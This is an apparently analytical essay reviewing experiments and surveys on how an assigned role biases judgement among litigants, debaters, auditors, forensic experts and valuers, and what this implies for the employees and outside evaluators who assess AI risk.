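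This design meets all three conditions for a clean test because it gave both sides the same evidence, assigned roles by chance and rewarded accuracy. The $1 bonus was small, but a student would have needed a settlement $10,000 better to earn the same amount.

Plaintiffs nevertheless guessed an award almost twice as high, on average, as defendants did. The gap was $14,527 in the first version of the experiment, which had 160 student participants, according to *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021), which reviews this research. Students in that version also remembered more arguments for their own side than for the other and expected a judge to find their own side's arguments stronger, according to *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019).

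The negotiations give some indication of whether the students believed their guesses. Suppose the plaintiff expects an award of P, the defendant expects D, and each would pay a further F in fees if they never settled. The plaintiff should accept anything above P − F and the defendant should pay anything up to D + F, so a deal is possible only if

P − D ≤ 2F.

In the first round F is $25,000, so a deal is possible even if the guesses differ by $50,000. That limit falls by $10,000 with each failed round, because neither side can recover fees already paid. By the fourth round, a gap of more than $20,000 rules out a deal. In a 1997 experiment with the same file, the guesses differed by an average of $6,562 among the 39 pairs who settled and $41,800 among the ten who didn't. Students with inflated guesses tended to hold out for them and lost money as a result, which suggests that they believed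 their guesses.

### Learning the role before or after reading

Stubborn people might both overrate their case and refuse to compromise, which could also explain the link between guesses and failed negotiations. To rule this out, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, varied when students learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, while others learned it just before negotiating, after they had read the file and written down their guesses.

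Among the 94 participants, the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses was $25,491 larger when they knew their roles before reading. This is unsurprising, because the students who learned their roles late had guessed before anyone was a plaintiff or a defendant. The more interesting result is that these students also settled more easily, even though by the time they negotiated they had roles and the same money at stake as everyone else.

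The bias seems to enter mainly while people are reading and weighing the evidence. If wanting to win were enough to distort a person's view of a case, these students would have become biased as soon as they learned which side they were on. Autor's notes explain that the experiment was based on the idea that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an existing unbiased estimate.

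AI assessors resemble the students who knew their roles from the start, because Anthropic's staff and METR's reviewers know whom they work for before they see any of a model's test results.

### Listing the weaknesses in one's own case

Two years later, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, tried to remove the bias without hiding anyone's role. Their participants were 98 MBA students, 70 from the University of Chicago and 28 from the University of Pennsylvania, whose negotiation results counted towards their course grades. In 23 of the 49 pairs, both students had to list the weaknesses in their own case after reading the file. The other 26 pairs were the control group.

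| | Control group (26 pairs) | Listed weaknesses (23 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's | $21,783 (3,956) | $4,676 (6,091) |
| Pairs who failed to settle | 35% (10) | 4% (4) |
| Rounds needed to settle | 4.08 (0.46) | 2.39 (0.34) |
| Legal fees per pair | $27,308 (3,785) | $13,478 (3,182) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors, which show how much each average would vary by chance between samples. They are large because the experiment was small. Nine control pairs failed to settle, compared with one pair that had listed weaknesses. Listing weaknesses reduced the gap in guesses by $17,107, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly $3,000 to $31,000. Babcock and colleagues concluded that students who considered their weaknesses showed no self-serving bias. Their data are consistent with that conclusion, but also with a remaining gap of about $17,000.

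Besides asking for a list, the instructions told plaintiffs that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and told defendants the opposite. A student could have adjusted the guess to follow this hint without reconsidering the case.

Another of the group's experiments makes that explanation less likely. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the experiment, in which researchers told students about the bias before they negotiated. The warning changed neither the size of the bias nor the number of settlements. The warned students expected the bias in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

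*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested a reminder instead of a warning. In a classroom exercise, 391 law students took part in a mock Supreme Court argument of a real insider-trading case, as counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant or justices. Afterwards they predicted the winner in an anonymous survey. Half of the students representing the government expected it to win, compared with a fifth of those representing the defendant and 40% of the justices. Most of the students had learned their role no more than 40 minutes earlier.

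In the last two semesters of the exercise, half of the students, chosen at random, first saw a reminder that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap between the two sides was 26 percentage points among students who saw the reminder and 31 points among those who had also learned their role in class but did not see it. Only 51 of the advocates saw the reminder, so it could have been anything from useless to very helpful. Alone, this result is weak evidence that reminders fail, but it agrees with the warning experiment and with older research on other biases that Stark and Milyavsky review.

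Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case has worked less well in later tests than in the first. Stark and Milyavsky assigned 468 students at twelve American law schools to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a personal injury case, and asked half of them to list the weaknesses in their case. Listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the judge's decision, but their views of a fair settlement remained biased. If the same holds for AI, an assessor who lists the flaws in a safety argument might estimate the probability of harm with less bias but still have a biased view of how much risk is acceptable.

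The method did not work with practising lawyers, even for predictions. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked 481 American lawyers, each with a real case heading for trial, to name the minimum result they would count as a win and the probability of achieving it. The lawyers were overconfident, and those randomly chosen to give reasons why they might fail before stating the probability were no better calibrated. The researchers suggested that people with a greater stake in the outcome may resist such exercises more. Timing may also matter, since the MBA students made their lists minutes after first reading the file, while the lawyers probably had settled views of their cases.

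### The 2019 replication

Hippel and Hoeppner repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory for *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (2019). As in the original, participants who knew their role before reading the file settled less often than those who learned it afterwards. They also found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of role on settlement, which supports the view that the bias arises while people assess the evidence.

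However, the effect was much smaller than in 1995. Schwardmann and colleagues compare the two experiments in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results vary. Knowing the role first widened the gap in guesses by 0.93 standard deviations in the original and 0.39 in the replication. If guesses varied as much in both, the original effect of $25,491 would shrink to about $10,700. The effect on judgements of fairness fell from 1.09 to 0.65 standard deviations.

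Hippel and Hoeppner also used a Bayesian analysis to test whether the effect on settlement was as large as the original study implied or absent. The new data favored no effect. They still called the replication successful because the results pointed in the same direction as before. Both descriptions are defensible, since an effect less than half its original size may be real and still fit the hypothesis of no effect better than it fits the original estimate. There is therefore still good reason to believe that role biases how people read a case file, but the dollar figures from the 1990s are probably too high.

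### Debaters who argue a side chosen by chance

Schwardmann and colleagues looked for the same bias outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions between 2019 and 2021. The organisers announce a motion, randomly assign teams to argue for or against it, and give them 15 minutes to prepare. The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries just before they spoke and again after the hour-long debate.

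Debaters estimated the probability that factual statements were true. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For example, one motion regretted the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement. The matching statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone, had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated the probability that the proposing side would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. Because those debates did not include their own, confidence in their own skill should not have affected this estimate.

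The payment rule applied a version of the quadratic penalty to the chance of winning a prize of up to €50, so participants had the best chance of winning if they answered honestly. This was a better safeguard against shaded answers than the $1 bonus in the motorcycle experiments.

After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters arguing for a motion thought factual statements that favoured it were 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did (standard error 1.1). They also rated the proposing side's chances in the other rooms 5.9 points higher (1.0). After the debate, the gaps were 5.1 and 7.9 points. Debaters had learned from their opponents and could name an average of 3.5 arguments for the other side, up from 2.8, but their beliefs had not clearly converged. Before the debate, role had no clear effect on how debaters divided money between charities.

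At the online competitions, debaters could win either €5 or €50 for an accurate answer, and the larger prize made no clear difference to the bias. If debaters had known the accurate answer but skewed their responses out of loyalty to their team, a tenfold increase in the reward should have made some of them stop. Most of the gap in factual beliefs also remained the next day, after the debaters had debated at least one other motion.

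The competitions' adjudicators, who are usually experienced debaters, predicted the bias quite well. They expected a gap of 7.7 points in confidence about the other rooms, and the actual gap at the online events was 7.2. Debaters therefore probably know that people come to believe the side they argue for, but they do it anyway. That fits the finding that warning litigants did not work.

The effects were smaller than in the laboratory, about a quarter of a standard deviation for each of the two beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues put their average effect, including the charity choices, at about 21% of the average in seven earlier experiments. They suggest that laboratory researchers may have chosen unusually divisive cases and that journals may have favoured striking results. The debating figures are probably the better guide to the size of the bias among skilled people doing something they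 care about.

### From students to career professionals

The evidence is mixed for a common objection to these experiments, that professionals would learn to avoid such a bias. Among debaters with above-median years of experience, the gap in factual beliefs was about 4 points instead of 10, but the gap in confidence about other rooms was no smaller. In Goodman-Delahunty's study, lawyers with more years of practice were no better calibrated. *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (Babcock, Farber and colleagues, 1995) even found over-optimism only among people with extensive experience of the role they were playing.

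Experience might not help, according to Babcock and colleagues, because a lawyer would have to lose many cases to notice a pattern, and would then have to blame their own judgement instead of the judges'. AI assessors get even less feedback about catastrophes.

The studies of working lawyers don't show that the role caused their overconfidence, because lawyers can choose their cases, and Goodman-Delahunty's also set their own goals and could influence the results. The student experiments do show that the role caused the bias, but the students held their roles briefly and had little to lose. No experiment of this kind has reproduced years of salary, shares, friendships at work and loyalty to a mission, which might make the bias much stronger. Spamann found no sign that the bias grew over five days. Students who had known their role that long showed a gap of 29 points, about the same as those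 who had just learned it. However, the two groups took the course in different semesters, and a result over five days is weak evidence about a whole career.

The size of the effect is also hard to extrapolate to rare events. For a claim that is about as likely as not, a gap of 7.2 points means one side says 53.6% and the other 46.4%, so their odds differ by a factor of about 1.33. If role changed the odds of a catastrophe by the same factor, one assessor would say 1% where another said 1.3%, a small difference compared with other disagreements about AI risk. But the effect varied greatly between debating motions, and nobody has measured it for probabilities this small or evidence this ambiguous.

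The students' task also differed from that of most AI assessors. Plaintiffs, defendants and debaters were all trying to win, and preparing to persuade others may have persuaded the students themselves. A developer's employee who writes a risk report arguing that a model is safe has a fairly similar task. Employees who run tests and outside evaluators asked for an honest opinion are closest to accountants and forensic psychologists, who may be paid by one side but have a professional duty to be impartial.

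## Accountants and forensic psychologists hired by one side

American law requires publicly traded companies to have outside auditors check their accounts for investors. The company pays the auditor, and its managers can replace one who gives them trouble. A forensic psychologist assessing an offender for a court case is in a similar position, since one side pays for an opinion that is supposed to favour neither. Unlike students in an experiment, auditors and forensic psychologists have professional training and a code of ethics that requires impartiality. If training and ethical codes stopped a role from affecting judgement, studies of these professions should find no bias.

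### Auditors working for a company or for an investor

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms five short problems that accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors read that the company in each problem had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for a potential investor in the company. The auditors, who had five years' experience on average, said whether they would accept the company's accounting and what they thought the right figures were.

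Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those working for the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, and those working for the investor accepted it 21% of the time. If role had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance just under 4% of the time. Neither age nor years of experience made a difference.

The effect is small, but the roles differed only by a few words on paper about a client the auditors would never meet. The auditors also had reason to be on their guard, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

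However, accepting or rejecting accounts is a decision, so the auditors may have differed in how much certainty they required and not in what they believed. Someone advising an investor could reasonably require more. The auditors' own figures, which are closer to a measure of belief, also favoured the company when it was the client, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Private estimates with a reward for accuracy

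The other two experiments dealt with this problem by asking for private estimates, though the participants were members of the public, 112 in each experiment. Each group of four had one person who wanted to buy a company called E-Settle, one who wanted to sell it, and an agent for each. All four read the same information. The agents wrote reports, which both the buyer and the seller saw, advising on the most the buyer should pay and the least the seller should accept.

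Each agent then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose estimate came within $3 million of that figure earned an extra $3.

| Average, in $ million | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second experiment: most the buyer should pay (public) | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
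| Second experiment: least the seller should accept (public) | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| Second experiment: private estimate | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |
| Third experiment: most the buyer should pay (public) | 12.2 | 21.4 | 9.2 |
| Third experiment: least the seller should accept (public) | 9.2 | 14.9 | 5.6 |
| Third experiment: private estimate | 11.3 | 16.5 | 5.2 |

The results suggest that the agents believed their biased estimates. When they were paid for accuracy and their client could not see the answer, the gap did not shrink in the second experiment, and most of it remained in the third. It should have closed if the agents had only been exaggerating in public to help their side.

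The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. In the second experiment, sellers' agents thought it had raised their estimates by $0.89 million on average, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. Together these amounts account for about an eighth of the gap, and the corresponding amounts in the third experiment account for about a third. Agents in the third experiment could also bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure. Of these agents, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that accurate.

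Moore and colleagues also tested whether money or friendship caused the bias. In the second experiment, some agents earned a fixed $9, some earned more when their side got a better price, and some could win future business from their client. In the third, all agents earned the fixed fee, but some never met their client, some sat next to the client, and some chatted with the client first. Neither pay nor closeness clearly changed the size of the bias. With about nine agents on each side in each condition, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, they show that people with no financial stake in the result can become biased. An AI evaluator that takes no money from developers removes one possible cause of bias, but others may remain.

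The agents may instead have given private estimates that were consistent with the advice they had already given their clients. Moore and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that professionals would feel more pressure to be consistent, and that people often adjust their beliefs to match their public statements. A wish for consistency also can't explain the results of the motorcycle experiments, in which students made their private guesses before they negotiated.

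### Forensic experts who scored the same offenders

Lawyers look for experts who are likely to support their case, so a difference between prosecution and defence experts in real trials could result from how they were chosen. Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues removed this possibility in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and deceived them about which side had hired them.

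A retired lawyer met the experts for 15 minutes, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*. He told half of them that he represented the prosecution and the other half that he represented the defence, and he gave each group a pep talk to match. The experts, who earned $400 each, then scored three real cases on two scales meant to help predict whether an offender will reoffend.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. On the PCL-R, a 40-point checklist of psychopathic traits, they averaged about three points higher in all three cases. The largest difference on either scale was 0.85 standard deviations, which means the average prosecution expert would score an offender higher than about 80% of defence experts would.

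Scores on the second scale, the Static-99R, shifted less. It mostly counts recorded facts, such as an offender's age and previous convictions, while the PCL-R asks experts to judge traits such as a lack of remorse. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training* attributes the difference to the PCL-R's reliance on clinical inference. An expert who has to interpret ambiguous evidence can favour one side without contradicting anything in the file.

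AI assessors also use both kinds of measure. Counting the tasks a model completes requires less interpretation than judging whether a strange answer is a sign of dangerous goals. If role affects AI assessors in the same way, they should disagree more about a model's goals than about its test scores.

Experts can choose how to present even a well-defined score. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts and found that their reporting practices differed with the side they usually worked for. According to Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation*, defence experts preferred to report five-year reoffending rates and stress uncertainty, while prosecution experts preferred ten-year rates and comparisons with high-risk offenders. The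 experts had chosen their work, so the survey does not show that their role caused the difference. This pattern resembles the disagreement between Anthropic and METR over how to describe the speed-up from AI.

Murrie's experiment shows less clearly whether the experts believed their scores. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) suggested that the bias was mainly unconscious, but that some experts might have been trying to please the side that hired them. The experts' later reaction suggests that they did believe their scores. Pacific Standard reported that they still did not see themselves as biased after the researchers sent them their scores to compare with others'. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports the same attitude in surveys of forensic evaluators, who see more bias in their colleagues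 than in themselves and think willpower and introspection can correct it.

### A weaker result in Germany

More recent research suggests the effect is less dependable than Murrie's result implies. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether a child's allegation of sexual abuse was credible. They randomly assigned participants to work for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. All had some knowledge of such assessments, though more than half were still students.

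Participants working for the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 out of 100 on average, and those working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated it at about 27. This difference was not statistically significant. Role did affect which evidence participants considered most important. The defence's experts chose more evidence against the allegation, though this result only just reached significance.

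German courts require experts to rule out other explanations before they call a statement credible, and participants in every group were sceptical. This strong professional rule may have led them to similar conclusions even though they disagreed about the evidence. The study may also have been too small to detect a modest difference in the conclusions.

Half the participants used a structured method that intelligence analysts developed. They listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and favoured the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method did not clearly reduce the bias. Someone filling in the table still has to decide which evidence to include and what it means.

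Participants working for the court rated the case 13 points harder on a 100-point scale than those working for the defence did. The court's letter had mentioned evidence on both sides, while the defence's had stressed only the weaknesses of the allegation. A one-sided briefing may therefore make a case seem clearer than it is, even when everyone reads the same file. New staff at a developer or an evaluator also hear their colleagues' views before they examine a model.

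### Business valuers

In a 2016 court case over the price of Dell's shares, one side's expert valued them at $28.61 each and the other's at $12.68, although both used the same method. Each side may have chosen an expert who already agreed with it. *Are Business Valuators Biased?* (Broekema, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2020) describes two experiments that ruled out such selection by randomly assigning valuers to clients.

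In the first experiment, 179 valuers with an average of 18 years' experience reviewed a short valuation of a struggling Dutch advertising agency that wanted money from a private equity firm. Valuers working for the private equity firm thought the agency was worth between €2.9 million and €5.5 million on average. Those working for the agency put it between €5.2 million and €8.4 million, a range with a midpoint 61% higher.

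In that experiment, the valuation under review came from the other side's expert, so participants may have been correcting for a rival's bias. The second experiment, with 138 other valuers, attributed the valuation to an independent expert hired jointly by both sides, and the gap shrank to 38%. Which side hired the valuers had no detectable effect on how severe they thought the agency's decline was. Valuers on both sides seem to have seen the company's condition similarly but disagreed when they put a value on it.

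As in the other studies, few participants thought they were biased themselves. In the second experiment, 23% did, while 42% thought the independent expert was biased. But unlike Moore's agents, the valuers earned nothing for accuracy, so some may have knowingly given figures that suited their client.

The figure in the valuation they were reviewing affected the valuers' estimates even more than the client did. In the first experiment, valuers who saw a figure of €14.3 million gave ranges centred on €7.9 million, while those who saw €4.4 million gave ranges centred on €3.0 million. Some of this difference was reasonable, because the higher valuation came with more optimistic forecasts. But people also tend to stay too close to the first number they see, even when they know it is irrelevant. An outside evaluator who starts from a developer's own estimate of risk could make this mistake no matter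 who pays for the review.

Role shifted the auditors' approvals by about 0.4 standard deviations, the valuers' figures by 0.5 to 0.7 and the forensic experts' scores by up to 0.85. The shift among Moore's untrained agents was larger, at 1.0 to 1.2. Training might reduce the bias, but the task probably matters at least as much, because the debaters, who had no duty to be impartial, shifted by only about 0.25.

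Broekema and colleagues cite one study in which auditors with more expertise were less susceptible to conflicts of interest, and another in which pressure to follow a professional group's norms cancelled the bias. A particular standard that colleagues expect may work better than a general duty to be objective, because colleagues can notice when someone falls short of it. A general duty may do little if people already believe they are meeting it.

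### Moral seduction

None of these experiments followed professionals through years of work with the same client. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals may gradually come under more pressure to slant their conclusions over that time, without noticing how far they have moved.

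In one example, an auditor lets a client use an accounting method at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are actively covering up what they have done. The auditor never had to decide to become corrupt, because each step was small and helped to justify the one before.

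An AI evaluator could gradually lower its standards in the same way, accepting one poorly supported risk report and then a slightly worse one, but METR's dispute with Anthropic in November does not fit that pattern.

A bad audit can destroy an accounting firm's reputation and expose it to lawsuits, which gives firms a reason to be careful even when a client wants leniency. But Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argue that these penalties are distant and uncertain, while the loss of a client is immediate. The person who makes the decision may also bear few of the consequences.

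Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing to approve a client's accounts would lose the firm $2 million, while approving them carries a 5% chance of a $60 million lawsuit. The expected cost of approval is $3 million, so the firm should refuse. But the partner in charge might lose $200,000 in pay by refusing, and only $1 million if the lawsuit happened. The partner's expected cost of approval is $50,000, which is less than the cost of refusing, so the partner has a financial reason to approve.

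The firm could fix this by making partners pay more when an audit fails, if partners judged the risk correctly. But if self-serving bias led the partner to put the chance of a lawsuit at 1%, the firm's expected cost would appear to be only $0.6 million, and approval would seem right for the firm too.

A firm can also employ people to catch such mistakes. Arthur Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud contributed to Andersen's collapse.

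The evidence for moral seduction is mostly indirect. The four-year example is a hypothesis, and many of the experiments behind the theory lasted less than a day. Researchers also disagree about whether auditors were more lenient towards clients that paid them large consulting fees, one of the pressures the theory emphasises. By 1999 the major accounting firms earned 70% of their profits from consulting and other non-audit work, so a strong effect might have been easy to find.

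The 2010 experiment with auditors did not support one part of the theory. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues had argued that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased figures than to produce biased figures themselves. If so, asking auditors for their own figures first should have made them stricter about the company's. The experiment varied the order of the two questions, but this made no clear difference.

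### Telling people about the conflict of interest

A common response to conflicts of interest is to disclose them, so that readers can make allowances. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral thesis, describes two experiments he ran with George Loewenstein and Don Moore to test whether disclosure helps.

In the first study, 147 students estimated the value of six jars of coins. Advisers could examine each jar closely, while estimators saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away and received a suggestion from an adviser. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In half of these conflicted cases, a note in large type told the estimator how the adviser was paid. Every adviser also gave a private estimate, with a bonus for accuracy.

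The second experiment, with 261 people, used the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Estimators had more information this time and kept the same adviser for all four rounds. Advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high guess, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high guess, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jars: adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
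| Jars: adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Jars: estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Houses: adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Houses: adviser's private estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Houses: estimator's earnings per round | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Disclosure made conflicted advisers exaggerate more. Estimators discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the exaggeration. For the houses, disclosure raised the average suggestion by about $19,000 and the average discount by about $14,000. Estimators earned over a third less than when the conflict was undisclosed.

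Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount their advice, and because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned. The experiments do not show how much each reason contributed.

The advisers' private estimates barely changed, so most of this bias was deliberate. Moore's agents, by contrast, were about as biased in private as in public. This may be because Cain's advisers had only a financial reason to mislead a stranger, while Moore's agents had to argue a client's case. Representing someone may change beliefs more than money does, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

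The second experiment, which used houses instead of jars, limits what can be concluded from the first. People had generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes moved an estimator closer to the truth. The increase in discounting after disclosure was also not statistically clear. With houses, estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, which shows that they understood the warning. They still lost money, but the rise in their average estimate could have been due to chance.

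Cain also warns against concluding that disclosure usually does harm. Disclosure should work better for experienced readers, such as institutional investors and managers in government agencies, who may have learned how much to discount biased advice. Officials who read many AI safety assessments could learn how much to discount predictions they can later check, but not predictions about catastrophic risks.

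## What people believe about AI, compared by employer

To allow for the influence of an assessor's job, a reader needs to know which way opinions differ between jobs, and by how much. Several surveys of opinion about AI have recorded where respondents work or what they do. Unlike the litigants and accountants in the experiments, these respondents chose their jobs, so the results can show how groups differ but seldom why they differ.

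### Academia and industry in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those contacted, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%. The invitations offered $50 and described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about AI risk would not be especially likely to reply.

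Respondents in academia and industry gave the same median probability, 5%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When asked to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents in industry gave a median 12.75% chance of an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% in academia. Both groups gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

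Comparing medians showed no sign that people in industry worried less about extinction, but it could easily miss a difference. If five people in one group answer 1, 2, 5, 8 and 10%, and five in another answer 1, 2, 5, 40 and 60%, both medians are 5%, but the averages are 5.2% and 21.6%. The real answers were similarly lopsided. On one version of the extinction question, the median across all respondents was 5% and the average was 16%.

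"Industry" also covers more than the few companies that train frontier models, and a survey of published authors misses people whose employers keep their work secret. Even if people in industry were as worried as everyone else, their role could still have changed their views, since worried people might have been more likely to go into industry and then become less worried there.

The wording of the question mattered more than the employer. Some respondents, chosen at random, gave the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Others gave the probability that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause it. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the first. Its average was also higher, at 19.4% compared with 16.2%. That difference is about 2.7 standard errors, so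 it is unlikely to be due to chance. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if a few words can double the median, small differences between employers in such surveys are weak evidence that their employees' beliefs differ.

Answers differed more by where respondents had studied and how much they had thought about the question than by employer. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. Those who had thought a lot about the question gave 9%, and those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Grace and colleagues warn that thinking about a risk may not cause the worry, since worried people have more reason to think about it.

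### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), separated out people who work on AI safety. It had 111 respondents and a response rate of about 10%. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Several statements concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

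| Average agreement (1 to 5) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
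| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them. Each of their averages is a multiple of 1/7, which suggests that only seven answered. The industry averages are similarly consistent with 14 respondents, and the academic averages with 55.

Even with such small groups, chance is unlikely to explain the largest differences. Safety researchers and industry respondents differed by 2 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. With groups of 7 and 14 and the spread of answers Field reports, the standard error of that difference is about 0.55 points. Academics and industry respondents differed by only 0.3 points on the same statement, with a standard error of about 0.36, so this survey also found no clear difference between those two groups.

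Selection could easily account for the safety researchers' answers. Most of them came from one AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. People who think the risk is overstated rarely apply for such a fellowship.

Field favors an explanation based on what people know. Most respondents knew little about ideas that are standard among safety researchers. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The people who knew least about these ideas were the least concerned. However, the correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that risks are overstated was only −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about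 it, which could explain some of the correlation.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. None of the texts clearly changed respondents' views. This counts against the idea that experts are unworried only because nobody has shown them the arguments, but reading a text for under five minutes is a weak test of what years of study might do. The sample was also small, since only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text.

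### Roles within AI development teams

*Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) compared jobs inside organisations. The researchers surveyed 414 people from 43 countries in August and September 2024, including developers, managers, testers and security specialists. They recruited 276 through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and the rest through online forums. Most respondents worked on products that use AI, often using models made by another company.

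The survey mainly measured how familiar people were with ethical principles and regulations, not how safe they thought their products were. Among the roughly three-quarters of respondents who had experience developing AI, managers reported the most familiarity with government and industry rules, and testers and security specialists the least. The differences between roles were statistically significant. Managers also reported the most familiarity with ethical principles, but those differences were not statistically significant.

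People in government and academia reported more familiarity with ethical principles than people in multinationals and start-ups. The difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.046), but not at the stricter threshold Baldwin and colleagues used because they were running 16 tests. If there were no real differences, 16 independent tests would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 56% of the time.

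Only the managers were asked anything close to a question about confidence. Of the 61 who answered, 85% thought their products incorporated ethical principles at least somewhat effectively. Only 52% of managers said their company regularly audited its AI systems for compliance with such principles, so some must have been confident without regular audits to rely on. Their confidence might be a bias that comes from managing the product, or it might reflect knowledge that managers get in other ways. Asking the developers and testers of the same products the same question would help to show which, since they also work for the company but have less responsibility for the overall result.

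### Anthropic's staff and the American public

The gap is much larger between a frontier developer's employees and the general public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys that Anthropic ran in August 2026. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions. The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but 91% of the employees expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

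More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected that by 2030 AI could handle four-fifths or more of the work they do now. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median forecast of US economic growth in 2030 was 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public.

These gaps are probably too large for role alone to explain. If opinions in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, the difference between 91% and 39% would be about 1.6 standard deviations. Randomly assigning debaters to a side shifted their beliefs by only about 0.25 standard deviations, and none of the experiments on litigants, auditors and forensic experts found a shift larger than about 1.2. Holding a job for years might have a stronger effect, but Anthropic's staff also differ from the public in what they know and in why they took the job.

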